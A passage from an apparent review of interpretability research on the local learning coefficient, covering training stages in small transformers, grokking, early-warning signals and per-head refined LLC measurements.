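Urdshals and Urdshals also trained the two-head model on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7 between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. The heads first divided the numbers as before, but one head's ranges kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. When the LLC reached its minimum, that head instead began to lower the scores of the numbers that the other head was copying. This resembles "copy suppression", a mechanism that earlier researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

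When the researchers replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, the model sorted just as accurately, but its loss rose slightly because it was less confident. The head had therefore been making the model more confident, whereas copy suppression in GPT-2 seems to make the model less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the heads adjust confidence in whichever direction suits the model's accuracy, which was very high for sorting.

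This change during training led the researchers to test the gaps themselves. In one series of experiments, they kept the average gap at about 5 and changed the variance. When the variance was 6.8 or less, one head did nearly all the sorting. Between 7.6 and 10.5, the second head suppressed copies, and from 10.8 upwards the two heads divided the numbers between them. The series is stronger evidence about causes than coinciding curves are, because the researchers deliberately changed one feature of the data. It shows that the data influence the model's structure, but not whether degeneracy does.

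### Changes that the curve missed

The list-sorting study is less clearly label-free than the study of the two transformers, because Urdshals and Urdshals chose stage boundaries partly by eye, using plots of what each head was doing as well as the LLC and the loss. They say they would have missed the stage with overlapping heads if they had used only peaks and troughs of their measures.

The plots also showed changes that did not appear in the LLC curve. In a model with three heads, one head switched to copy suppression around step 5,859. The loss on lists with smaller gaps fell at the same time, but the switch did not show up in any other measure. With 202 vocabulary tokens instead of 52, the model first divided the numbers between its heads and later seemed to reach a different solution, in which one head contributed across the whole range. This change lowered the loss slightly but not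 the LLC. In a model trained on lists with some neighbouring numbers swapped, the heads took on opposite roles, again without a fall in the LLC.

These misses matter because they would be harder to catch in a larger model. Researchers can inspect every head in models this small, but in a larger one they would have no complete set of plots to compare with the curve, and could easily mistake a flat LLC for a period without structural change. The study cannot establish how common such misses are, because it has few repeated runs and its sampler settings differ greatly between models, with step sizes between 0.000001 and 0.001.

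### A solution that appears and is later replaced

Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that learn a general method and then abandon it. They trained networks of 2.65 million parameters on the same kind of regression task as the 51,717-parameter model, but with eight multipliers and sixteen examples per sequence. They drew the hidden rule for each sequence from a fixed list instead of making a new one each time. The list contained between 1 and 32,768 rules, and one further run had no limit on the number of rules.

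When the rules come from a fixed list, two strategies work well. The first is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the examples while keeping the multipliers small, and it works for any rule. The second is to memorise the list and average its rules, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. Memorising always gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as the list gets longer, and it fails on new rules.

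With up to 128 rules, the finished transformers behaved as if they had memorised the list. With 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 they were in between. The transient solution appeared in models with 16 to 128 rules, whose loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. The turning point came later for longer lists, at about step 2,600 for 16 rules, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128. Examining only the finished models would not reveal that they had once been able to handle new rules.

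The free energy formula offers an explanation if ridge regression has the lower LLC and memorising has the lower loss. To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the finished transformers. As the explanation requires, the LLC of transformers that had memorised their lists rose with the number of rules in the list, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the list length where the transient solution first appeared.

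The researchers did not track the LLC during training, so they did not show that it rises when a model switches from one method to the other. They measured the LLC for ridge regression in models trained on very many rules, not in the 64-rule model as it passed close to that solution. The LLC of the memorising models also stopped rising when the number of rules exceeded 32. This surprised the researchers, because a longer list should take more information to store. They suspect that these transformers had not fully memorised their lists.

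Another difficulty is that the transformers with the longest lists never switched away from ridge regression. Memorising still gives a lower loss for those lists, so a Bayesian learner would switch eventually. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the transformers didn't. They suggest that the networks may have been too small, trained too briefly, or less able to learn late in training. Gradient descent may also differ from Bayesian learning here.

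Comparison with the other two studies shows that the direction of an LLC change is weak evidence about generalisation. In these transformers, a model that memorises 64 rules has a higher LLC than one with the general method. But in the earlier regression model, the LLC fell as the model became worse at handling unusual inputs, and in the sorting model trained on close numbers, it fell as the model became worse on lists with wider gaps. A rising LLC can therefore accompany either the gain or the loss of a general ability, and a falling LLC does not mean that a model is becoming more general.

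Carroll and colleagues detected the transient solution with a different signal, the models' predictions. They recorded every model's predictions at every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the researchers had not specified either method. Models with lists of intermediate length moved towards ridge regression along this direction and then turned away. Random walks can produce similar bends, so the researchers relied on the bends only because the loss on new rules changed direction at the same time.

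## Do simpler measures show the same changes, and which moves first?

In small networks, the loss curve and simple measures of curvature show some of the same changes as the LLC, but no single measure shows all of them. Several signals change before a model's behaviour does, but none of the experiments below used one to forecast a change that had not yet begun.

### Curvature and loss in the regression transformer

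Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in their regression model. The curvature and the LLC rose together early in the second stage. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both fell early in the third stage, and the curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000. The researchers say the Hessian statistics reveal only one of the four stage boundaries in the LLC curve, because the directions of greatest curvature dominate these statistics and hide changes in flatter directions.

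This comparison treats the LLC boundaries as the correct answer, but the curvature may have reflected a change in behaviour that they don't mark. The curvature turned at step 20,000, and from about step 23,000 the model's later predictions stopped improving relative to its middle ones. A single near match could be chance.

In the regression run, the loss curve showed the stage boundaries better than the Hessian did. Hoogland and colleagues say that the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, unlike those in the language model. The LLC therefore added only the boundaries at steps 126,000 and 320,000, in the period when the normalisation weights were collapsing and the loss was hardly falling.

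### Dimension and Fisher information in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used other measures to study a larger model, BERT. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied the polygons.) BERT is a 12-layer transformer that learns by predicting hidden words in a text. During training, some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object.

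The researchers compared these heads' attention with the grammatical structure of newspaper sentences. They also tested grammatical ability with pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", where the model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability. In all three training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Attention that matched grammatical structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and grammatical ability began to improve sharply later in the drop.

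Neither test is label-free, but two of their other measures are. One is the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest with probability 2^(−d). This probability is 1/4 in two dimensions and about 1/1000 in ten dimensions, so the observed distances give an estimate of d. Both d and the LLC are exponents in volume laws, but d describes how the model's representations are spread out, while the LLC describes how its weights can vary.

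The intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, particularly steeply just before grammatical attention appeared. It rose only between that point and the improvement in grammatical ability. The squared length of the loss gradient, used as a stand-in for the Fisher information, also rose sharply in this interval and stopped rising when ability improved. The gradient result may add little information beyond the loss curve, because under plain gradient descent the loss falls at a rate proportional to this squared length.

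To test whether grammatical attention matters, the researchers penalised it during training. After 300,000 steps, the penalised models chose the correct sentence 62% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary models, and they never showed the sharp improvement. When the penalty only delayed grammatical attention, the improvement came later too. The early structural change therefore seems to contribute to the later ability. Grammatical attention reliably appeared before the improvement, but among 25 BERT models trained from different random starting points, those with more accurate grammatical attention were not better at grammar.

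The penalised models improved abruptly at using long contexts, then shorter ones, and so on, but their overall loss fell smoothly and didn't show these steps. Nobody measured the LLC in these runs, so we don't know whether it would have shown them.

### Coincidence, lead and prediction

Claims about timing come in three strengths. A signal coincides with a change in behaviour if both curves change at about the same training step. It leads the change if it changes earlier, which researchers can check after training by comparing the curves. It predicts the change if someone could use the signal alone, before the behaviour starts to change, to tell whether the change will happen and roughly when.

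Finding a signal that changes before a behaviour appears is much easier than finding one that predicts the behaviour. Loss drops at the very start of training, before almost everything a network learns later, but this happens in nearly every run, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular behaviour will appear. A predictive signal has to look different in runs where the behaviour never appears.

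By this standard, the BERT experiments show that one abrupt change comes before another. The researchers placed each change at the step where its curve bends most sharply upwards, and nobody can identify that step until the curve is complete.

### Grokking as a test of timing

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) measures the delay as the number of passes through the data from when training accuracy comes within 5% of its maximum to when test accuracy does. The usual task is modular addition, where counting wraps around like the hours on a clock. With 53 numbers, zero follows 52, so 30 + 40 gives 17. The network is trained on some of the sums and tested on the rest.

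Grokking suits a test of timing because the network fits the training data long before it generalises. The training loss drops early and gives no sign of the later improvement in generalisation. But the delay doesn't depend on the task alone. The same paper turned steady learning into grokking by enlarging the network's initial weights, without changing the data, the architecture or the regularisation.

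In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC throughout such runs. Their network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. They trained it on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums of two numbers from a set of 53, and repeated the main experiment from 100 random starting points.

On average, the network fitted the training data almost immediately, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose to a peak and then declined as that accuracy climbed. Its curve closely resembled the loss on unseen sums, even though the researchers computed the LLC only from training data. They interpret the decline as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one with a similar training loss. Carroll and colleagues' transformers went from a general method to memorising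 instead, but the memorising solution also had the higher LLC.

The Hessian trace would have detected grokking as well as the LLC did. Both peaked before the main rise in accuracy on unseen sums, and the trace followed the LLC closely until generalisation was complete. The LLC then fell to a plateau while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued training flattened the loss along some directions in parameter space and made it steeper along the rest.

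The trace also took less computation than the LLC. It can be estimated by multiplying the Hessian by a vector of random signs and taking the dot product of the result with the same vector, which equals the trace on average. Software can do this without computing the whole Hessian. The researchers used 100 random vectors for each trace and 2,100 sampling steps for each LLC. Hoogland and colleagues' argument that the LLC scales better applies to computing the full Hessian, which estimating the trace doesn't require.

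These runs clearly support the claim that the changes happen together. The early peak also suggests that the measure moves before accuracy on unseen sums rises, but the main evidence is curves averaged over 100 runs, without a lead time for each run. Nobody can recognise a peak until the curve has come down, and by then the accuracy may already be rising. The paper also doesn't compare these curves with runs that never generalised, so it can't show that the peak predicts grokking.

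Cullen and colleagues also found that with higher learning rates, the LLC's peak was lower and the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on unseen sums was smaller on average over the run. A low peak could therefore go with a short delay in generalizing simply because the learning rate affects both.

### What the formulas say about grokking

Cullen and colleagues also derived exact coefficients for their type of network. With p numbers in the addition task, each hidden neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so at most 3p − 1 directions per neuron matter. If all of them do, a general solution with K neurons has

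λ = ½ · K · (3p − 1)

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the size used in the main experiment, the formula gives 80,896, which is close to half the total number of weights (81,408). It therefore implies almost no degeneracy apart from the rescaling of each neuron.

For the memorising solution, the paper assumes that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights are trained. The LLC then lies between ½ · p · (2p − 1) and ½ · p · K, or about 2,800 and 27,100 for the same network. The formulas give the general solution a higher LLC, the opposite of the paper's account of grokking, but the two values are not comparable because the memorising formula treats two thirds of the weights as fixed. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking comes only from the sampling experiments.

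The formula for the general solution also holds only if the data can distinguish all the directions it counts. It counts 161,792 directions for the main network, but the complete addition table contains only 148,877 output values (53 for each of the 2,809 sums). Changes in the weights cannot affect the outputs in more independent ways than there are output values, so the true LLC must be lower than the formula gives. Cullen and colleagues call the formula a reference value and warn that trained networks may have lower LLCs.

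They tested it by measuring the final LLC for different values of p and K, and the LLC grew linearly with each. This is weak support, because half the number of weights and the upper limit for memorising also grow linearly with both. Wider networks also had higher LLCs even though all of the networks generalised, so an LLC value can help to separate memorising from generalising only among networks of the same size.

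### Can the size of the change explain the delay?

If the general solution has a lower free energy than the memorising one, a larger difference might make a network grok sooner. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested a version of this relationship borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the delay before grokking tended to be lower when the free-energy difference was larger, but the relationship was weak.

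Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but in the paper's formula the delay grows exponentially with the same difference, so the line should slope upwards. The chemical analogy is also incomplete, because reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states. The experiment did not measure this height, and Lakkapragada leaves estimating it to future work. In a second test, on 60 small networks of the kind that form polygons, the direction of the slope depended on how the analysis identified transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

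Even a strong relationship would not have made it possible to forecast the delay in this experiment, because calculating the difference requires the LLC after grokking, which is available only once the delay is over.

The same paper examined how the estimated LLC grows as problems become harder:

| Model | What increased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | Degree, from 1 to 1,000 | Estimates below half the degree, and lower for narrower input ranges |
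| Linear network, 100 inputs and outputs | Hidden units, from 1 to 100 | Close to the theoretical curve, with coefficients about 13% too low |
| Autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input | Dimension of the data | Almost exactly linear growth |

Lakkapragada suggests that the polynomial estimates are low because different polynomials can agree on a limited range of inputs, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical. A more likely cause is that high powers of small numbers are tiny. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a change in the coefficient of x¹⁰ affects the squared error about a million times less than if they lie between −1 and 1. The sampler can then move in this direction with almost no change in loss, although the exact LLC counts the direction in full.

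The experiments also varied problem difficulty and model size together. Raising the degree of a polynomial adds coefficients, and the autoencoder's middle layer grew by 256 weights for each extra dimension of its data. The linear growth may therefore reflect the larger network rather than the harder problem.

### A signal with a long lead

The longest leads come from a different measure of the landscape, the commutator defect, which Xu (2026) used in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. It measures how much the order of two training steps matters. From one checkpoint, the program takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B. It then returns to the checkpoint and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step lengths. It would be zero if the gradients were the same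 everywhere, so a high value indicates curvature.

The defect can also rise because gradients shrink. If all the gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the end points halves but the product of the step lengths falls to a quarter, so the defect doubles. Gradients often shrink once a network has fitted its training data, so part of the rise may reflect memorisation.

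Xu trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations with 97 numbers. Four of the operations led to grokking, and in all 12 of those runs the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. But it also grew by a factor of 30 to 50 on the two operations where the networks never generalised. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Using it to predict whether a network will generalise would therefore have produced false positives.

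A follow-up, Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the measurements to two further tasks. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in the Dyck task it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The defect again rose before lasting generalisation in nearly every run, although one SCAN run generalised without a detectable rise. But the time of the rise says little about when generalisation will follow, as runs that differ only in their random seed show:

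| Task | Learning rate | Step at which the defect rose | Step of lasting generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |

Xu emphasises that the lead grows faster than the time to generalisation, and on SCAN it scales as that time to the power 1.18. A signal that always appeared at step 1,000 would give almost the same result. If one run generalised at step 2,000 and another at step 100,000, the leads would be 1,000 and 99,000 steps, which corresponds to a power of 1.17. We would therefore expect this pattern if the defect rises early in training whatever happens later.

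The length of a lead also depends on how researchers date the behaviour. In one Dyck run with a high learning rate, the defect rose at step 900, just as accuracy on unseen sequences first passed 98%. Accuracy did not stay above 98% for three consecutive tests, as Xu's criterion requires, until step 11,900. The lead is therefore 11,000 steps by that criterion, but zero if the behaviour is dated from the first crossing.

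In both papers, Xu also restricted each gradient to a small subspace containing the main directions of earlier training, which prevented or delayed generalisation. In the arithmetic networks, the subspace had about two dozen dimensions out of 290,000, so this restriction would probably hinder learning whatever the role of curvature. Xu also increased the defect, which is a more specific test. This had no effect in modular arithmetic and roughly halved the time to generalisation on Dyck. On SCAN, a mild increase helped, but a large one prevented generalisation within the time allowed.

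### Has anyone fixed a prediction in advance?

No study here recorded a forecast for a particular run before its behaviour changed. Xu's follow-up came closest, because it detected a rise in the defect with the rule from the arithmetic experiments and did not adjust that rule to fit the new tasks. The rule required a tenfold increase over the starting value and a defect of at least 20. The order of events mostly held, but Xu calculated the lead times after the runs had finished.

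The follow-up also shows why such tests matter, because another possible warning sign failed on one of the tasks. In modular arithmetic, most of the movement of the attention weights early in training had been along a single direction, found with principal component analysis, and that direction's share had begun to fall before the network grokked. The same happened on Dyck, where in one run the share peaked at step 600 and the network generalised at step 2,900. On SCAN, the share kept rising during and after generalisation, so a fall would have come too late to serve as a warning.

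## Can it show which part of a network is changing?

In a whole network's LLC curve, a rise in one attention head's LLC can hide a fall in another's. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, separated these changes by measuring the LLC for one component at a time, on a chosen kind of data, or both. In a small language model, the curves for individual heads fell into groups that closely matched the heads' roles. But measuring one part at a time can miss structure that several parts share.

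### Two ways to refine the LLC

The weight-refined LLC divides a checkpoint's weights into v*, the weights of one component, and u*, all the others. It keeps u* fixed and lets only the component's weights vary. The data-refined LLC lets every weight vary but measures the loss on a distribution q′ that the researcher chooses, such as computer code, instead of the training distribution. This doesn't involve retraining the model on the new data.

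When researchers use both refinements, vol(ε) is the volume of the settings of v near v* whose loss on q′, with u* fixed, is within ε of the checkpoint's loss. The refined LLC is

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

This is the exponent from the volume law, written in terms of halving the tolerance. If v includes all the weights and q′ is the training distribution, the formula gives the ordinary LLC. To estimate the refined LLC, the program runs SGLD with data from q′, drops the part of each step that would change u, and multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ.

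The LLCs of the parts don't generally add up to the LLC of the whole. Suppose the excess loss is (u+v)², where u is a weight in one head and v is a weight in another. Each head has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is held fixed. The two together also have an LLC of 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other.

The definition also assumes that no nearby setting of the component has a lower loss on q′, but training gives little reason to expect this. Suppose half the training data are code and half are prose, and a single weight w has a loss of (w−1)² on code and (w+1)² on prose. Training settles at w = 0, where increasing w would still lower the loss on code. With the sampler settings that Wang and colleagues used (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), ideal sampling on code would give an estimate of about −12. Real conflicts between kinds of data are probably milder, but they could still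 make a component look less important on code than it is.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a "behavioral loss" that avoids this problem by comparing the altered network's outputs with the checkpoint's own outputs instead of with the correct answers. The checkpoint is then a minimum on any data. However, the resulting LLC describes how freely the weights can vary without changing the outputs, which is stricter than keeping the same average performance.

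### Sixteen heads and their roles

Wang and colleagues studied the same training run of the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. They estimated an LLC for each of the model's 16 heads throughout training. They number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 in the second layer.

To find out what each head did without using the LLC, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average and looked for the 1,000 tokens, in 100,000 samples of text, whose loss rose most. A program compared these tokens with a list of patterns, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. They identified four types of head:

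| Type | Heads | Role at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attends to the current token, purpose unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue repeated sequences |
| Multigram | The other 11 | Predict common sequences of tokens |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, that need not be adjacent. Three of the multigram heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) specialise in closing brackets, quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor". The evidence for these roles is strongest for head 1:5, where bracket patterns accounted for 98% of the most affected tokens. They accounted for only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7, and for these two heads the researchers relied more on their own reading.

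The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with four standard clustering methods, without giving them the head types. With two groups in the second layer, three of the methods separated the induction heads from the rest, and the fourth put heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. With three groups in the first layer, two methods matched the head types exactly. The other two put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads into two groups.

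This is a close match for so few heads. A random division of the first layer into groups of five, two and one would match the types once in 168 attempts, and a random pair from the second layer would be the induction heads once in 28. But Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. In the first layer, two groups scored higher than three on a common measure of how well groups are separated (0.58 against 0.43), and two groups would not have isolated the current-token head. They consider such measures unreliable with only eight curves per layer.

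In the second layer, a head's final LLC also reflected how much it had memorised. Heads with higher values tended to predict more distinct multigrams, while the induction and bracket-matching heads, whose behaviour has a short description, had lower values. The induction heads are very important to the model despite their lower values, so LLC is a poor guide to a head's importance.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more training runs. Groups fitted to the first run sorted most heads in the new runs correctly, even though two of the four runs had only one induction head and one previous-token head. Separate curves were also useful because the multigram heads' LLCs began to fall after the second stage in every run, while in some runs the whole-model LLC never fell during the third stage. Hoogland and colleagues had found the third stage in all five of their runs, so whether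 it appears in the whole-model curve may depend on the sampler settings, which differed between the studies.

### What code data added

On ordinary text, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly the same LLC at the end of training. Code contains many repeated names and phrases, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher LLCs on code and the multigram heads to have lower ones. Both predictions held, and 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code than 1:7. The researchers also removed each head's contribution to see which tokens the model then predicted worse. The tokens most affected by removing 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those most affected by removing 1:7.

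In the code curves, the LLC of head 1:7 also peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed one head at a time and tracked in-context learning, again by comparing predictions of the 500th and 50th tokens. Each time, in-context learning appeared at about the time the remaining head's LLC peaked. Induction heads form in a single event according to the whole-model stages, but the refined curves suggest two.

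Most other datasets added much less information. When the researchers measured the whole model on children's stories, scientific abstracts or other human languages, the curves looked like the original curve shifted up or down. Data refinement worked best when researchers already had reason to expect a dataset to exercise some heads more than others, so it is less label-free than weight refinement.

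### How the work led to a multigram circuit

A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in different layers to work together. The two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model around the third stage, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of heads working together there. To measure each head's LLC, they replaced the correct answers with the predictions of a separately trained one-layer transformer. The LLC then reflects what the head contributes to patterns that the simpler model can also predict.

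During the third stage, the LLC on this target began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads and rise in the second layer. By the end of training, the LLC relative to its value on ordinary text had fallen much more in the first-layer heads than in the second layer's multigram heads. This was surprising because removing the first-layer heads still made the model worse at predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had stopped handling some simple sequences and started to pass information to the second layer.

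Other tests supported this idea. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "transformation", but by the end of training it mainly handled brackets. The processing of phrases such as "years ago" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0. The second layer's multigram heads also began to read more strongly from the part of the residual stream where the first layer's multigram heads write.

In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the outputs of the first layer's multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input to the bracket-matching head 1:5. On artificial sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, the loss on the closing marks rose at about the time they expected the heads' role to change. For simple parentheses, the replacement did some harm during the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training. Head 1:5 therefore seems to need the earlier heads for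 nested brackets but not for simple ones.

Wang and colleagues call this cooperation the multigram circuit. They believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The LLC helped them find it by showing which heads had changed on the simpler target, but the researchers had the idea of using a one-layer model, and interventions provided the evidence for the mechanism. The direct test also covers only one receiving head and one kind of artificial sentence.

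### Would simpler measurements have found the same heads?

Wang and colleagues also computed the Hessian trace for each head. The trace separated some of the same groups, but its curves were noisier and their peaks harder to identify. The results on code were inconclusive. For the whole model, the trace showed the boundaries after the first and third stages but not the one after the second.

Removing a head's contribution and recording the rise in loss takes less computation than estimating its LLC. This method made heads 1:6 and 0:5 less distinct than the LLC did, but it showed more clearly that 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, when that head attended mainly to spaces. At the end of training, ranking the heads by LLC gave a similar order to ranking them by Hessian trace or by a version of this test that replaces a head's output with its output on a different text.

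The sampler settings may explain some of the resemblance between the LLC estimates and the trace. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction needs a curvature of about 6.7 to contribute half of its full value. Well below that, its contribution is roughly proportional to its curvature, as in the trace. But the largest curvature in this model, about 5,000, adds its full value to the trace and no more than 1/2 to the LLC estimate. The estimates may therefore behave partly like a trace that limits the influence of the directions with the highest curvature, which would also make them steadier. In this experiment, the refined LLC gave clearer curves than the alternatives, but most of its information about the finished heads could be obtained with less computation.

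### Why separate modules should leave a trace

So far the measurements concern parts of the network that people chose in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to use degeneracy to find the parts, by looking for modules, groups of components that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network. Their main claim is that, other things being equal, a more modular network has a lower LLC.

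The argument starts with free directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss. Suppose one module has a free weight s and another has a free weight t. If the modules are separate, each weight can take any value regardless of the other, and the pair adds nothing to the LLC. If the modules interact, the excess loss might be s²t², which gives the cross-shaped landscape from earlier. Each weight is then free only while the other is zero, and the pair adds 1/2 to the LLC.

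In a network, the modules interact because the second uses some values that the first computes. A change inside the first module is certain not to interfere with the second only if it leaves those shared values unchanged. Each shared value is therefore an extra constraint, which Bushnaq and colleagues represent by adding the squared change in that value to the first module's loss. Extra constraints cannot add freedom, so the LLC of this constrained loss is at least as high as that of the original loss.

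Weak connections should restrict the weights less. If a value reaches the second module through a connection of strength w, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that, at a loss tolerance of ε, it removes a fraction

1 − 2 · log w / log ε

of the freedom that a connection of strength 1 would remove. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a connection of strength 0.1 removes half as much, and one of 0.01 or less removes nothing. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore cost as much freedom as a single one of strength 1. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest searching for modules by dividing the network so that the total of these logarithmic costs between the parts is as small as possible.

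They present this as a heuristic argument, and it has a significant gap. They hold the weights between modules fixed, but in a real network those weights can vary too, and nobody has shown how much freedom this adds. A non-modular network could also have a lower LLC for some unrelated reason. And even if modular solutions are more degenerate, training will favour them only to the extent that it resembles Bayesian learning.

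In later work, Wang and colleagues showed that heads with different roles have different curves, but they did not compare modular networks with non-modular ones. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) came closer to testing the role of interactions. They found that, in Pythia-1B, the curvature shared by two components tracks how the effect of removing both differs from the effects of removing each separately. This supports the idea that interactions are reflected in the geometry, but it does not test whether modularity lowers the LLC. That would require comparing networks with the same task and loss but different degrees of modularity.

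### When two parts do the same job

The cross also describes redundancy, which is a serious problem for measuring one part at a time. Suppose two heads can each supply the same answer, with strengths a and b, and the network's output is

f = a + b − ab

If the correct output is 1, either head is enough by itself. At a = b = 1, setting a to 0 gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and setting b to 0 also gives 1. Setting both to 0 gives 0, so the network fails completely.

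The squared error is (1−a)²(1−b)², which is the loss s²t² with s = 1−a and t = 1−b. If one head varies while the other stays fixed at 1, the loss never changes, so each head has an LLC of 0, but together they have an LLC of 1/2. A researcher who saw only the separate values could wrongly conclude that neither head did anything. Removing one head at a time would mislead in the same way, and Ji and colleagues mention "backup heads" in real language models as an example.

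Measuring the heads together solves the problem in theory, but the sampler also has to move far enough. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, ideal sampling of both strengths gives an estimate of about 0.33. With γ = 200, as in the head experiment, the estimate is less than 0.001, because the pull keeps both strengths so close to 1 that the loss hardly changes. There are also many combinations to measure, since sixteen heads form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three, and more than three heads might share a job.

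### Who decides what counts as a part?

Researchers can use the refined LLC without naming a head's function, but they still have to decide that a head is the right unit to measure. That choice is reasonable, since heads are the only components that move information between tokens. But engineers divided attention into heads before training began, and what the network learns doesn't have to follow that division. For example, head 1:3 helps with split constructions, abbreviations and one kind of quotation mark, and the multigram circuit extends across both layers.

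Sometimes the boundary between two heads is arbitrary even for the network's own calculations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if two heads in a layer attend to exactly the same positions, some of the information one carries can move to the other, and adjusting how the heads write their outputs then leaves the result unchanged. If each head works with d numbers per token, this exchange provides up to 2d² extra free directions, or 2,048 when d is 32. Both heads have to change together, so a measurement that keeps one fixed cannot detect this freedom.

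One alternative is to learn the parts from the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides the weights into simple pieces so that each input uses as few of them as possible. A piece can span more than one head. The method also finds the inputs on which each piece can be removed without harm, whereas researchers using the data-refined LLC must choose those inputs first. Researchers can also keep the heads as units but group them by how they respond to changes in the data.

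## Can structure be grouped without naming it?

Researchers can group the parts of a network, and the tokens those parts help to predict, without first naming any mechanism. They calculate how each part responds to many small changes in the data, then look for parts or tokens with similar responses. In a small language model, this method recovered the induction circuit. In a larger one, it produced hundreds of token groups, many of which people could describe afterwards. Although the grouping needs no labels, researchers usually need them to find out whether a group means anything.

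### A small push and its response

Physicists often study a material by applying a weak force and measuring the response. In a weak magnetic field, for example, some materials become magnetised along the field and others slightly against it. The ratio of this magnetisation to the field is the magnetic susceptibility, which depends on the material's internal structure. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to neural networks.

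The perturbation is a small shift in the data distribution, such as a little extra computer code. Without retraining the network, the researchers calculate how this shift would change the average loss of parameter settings near the checkpoint when only one component's weights vary.

Let L be the loss on the original data and L′ the loss on the new data. If the new data replace a fraction h of the original, the loss becomes L + h(L′ − L). In SGLD sampling, this change multiplies the weight of each nearby parameter setting by e^(−nβh(L′−L)), so settings with relatively low loss on the new data gain weight.

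Let φ be the excess loss on the original data when only the component's weights vary. For very small h, the average of φ changes at a rate of −nβ times the covariance of φ and L′ − L. (A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.) Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The covariance uses only samples drawn with the original data, so the researchers can reuse one set of samples for many shifts. χ is roughly proportional to the rate at which the component's refined LLC would change as the data shift.

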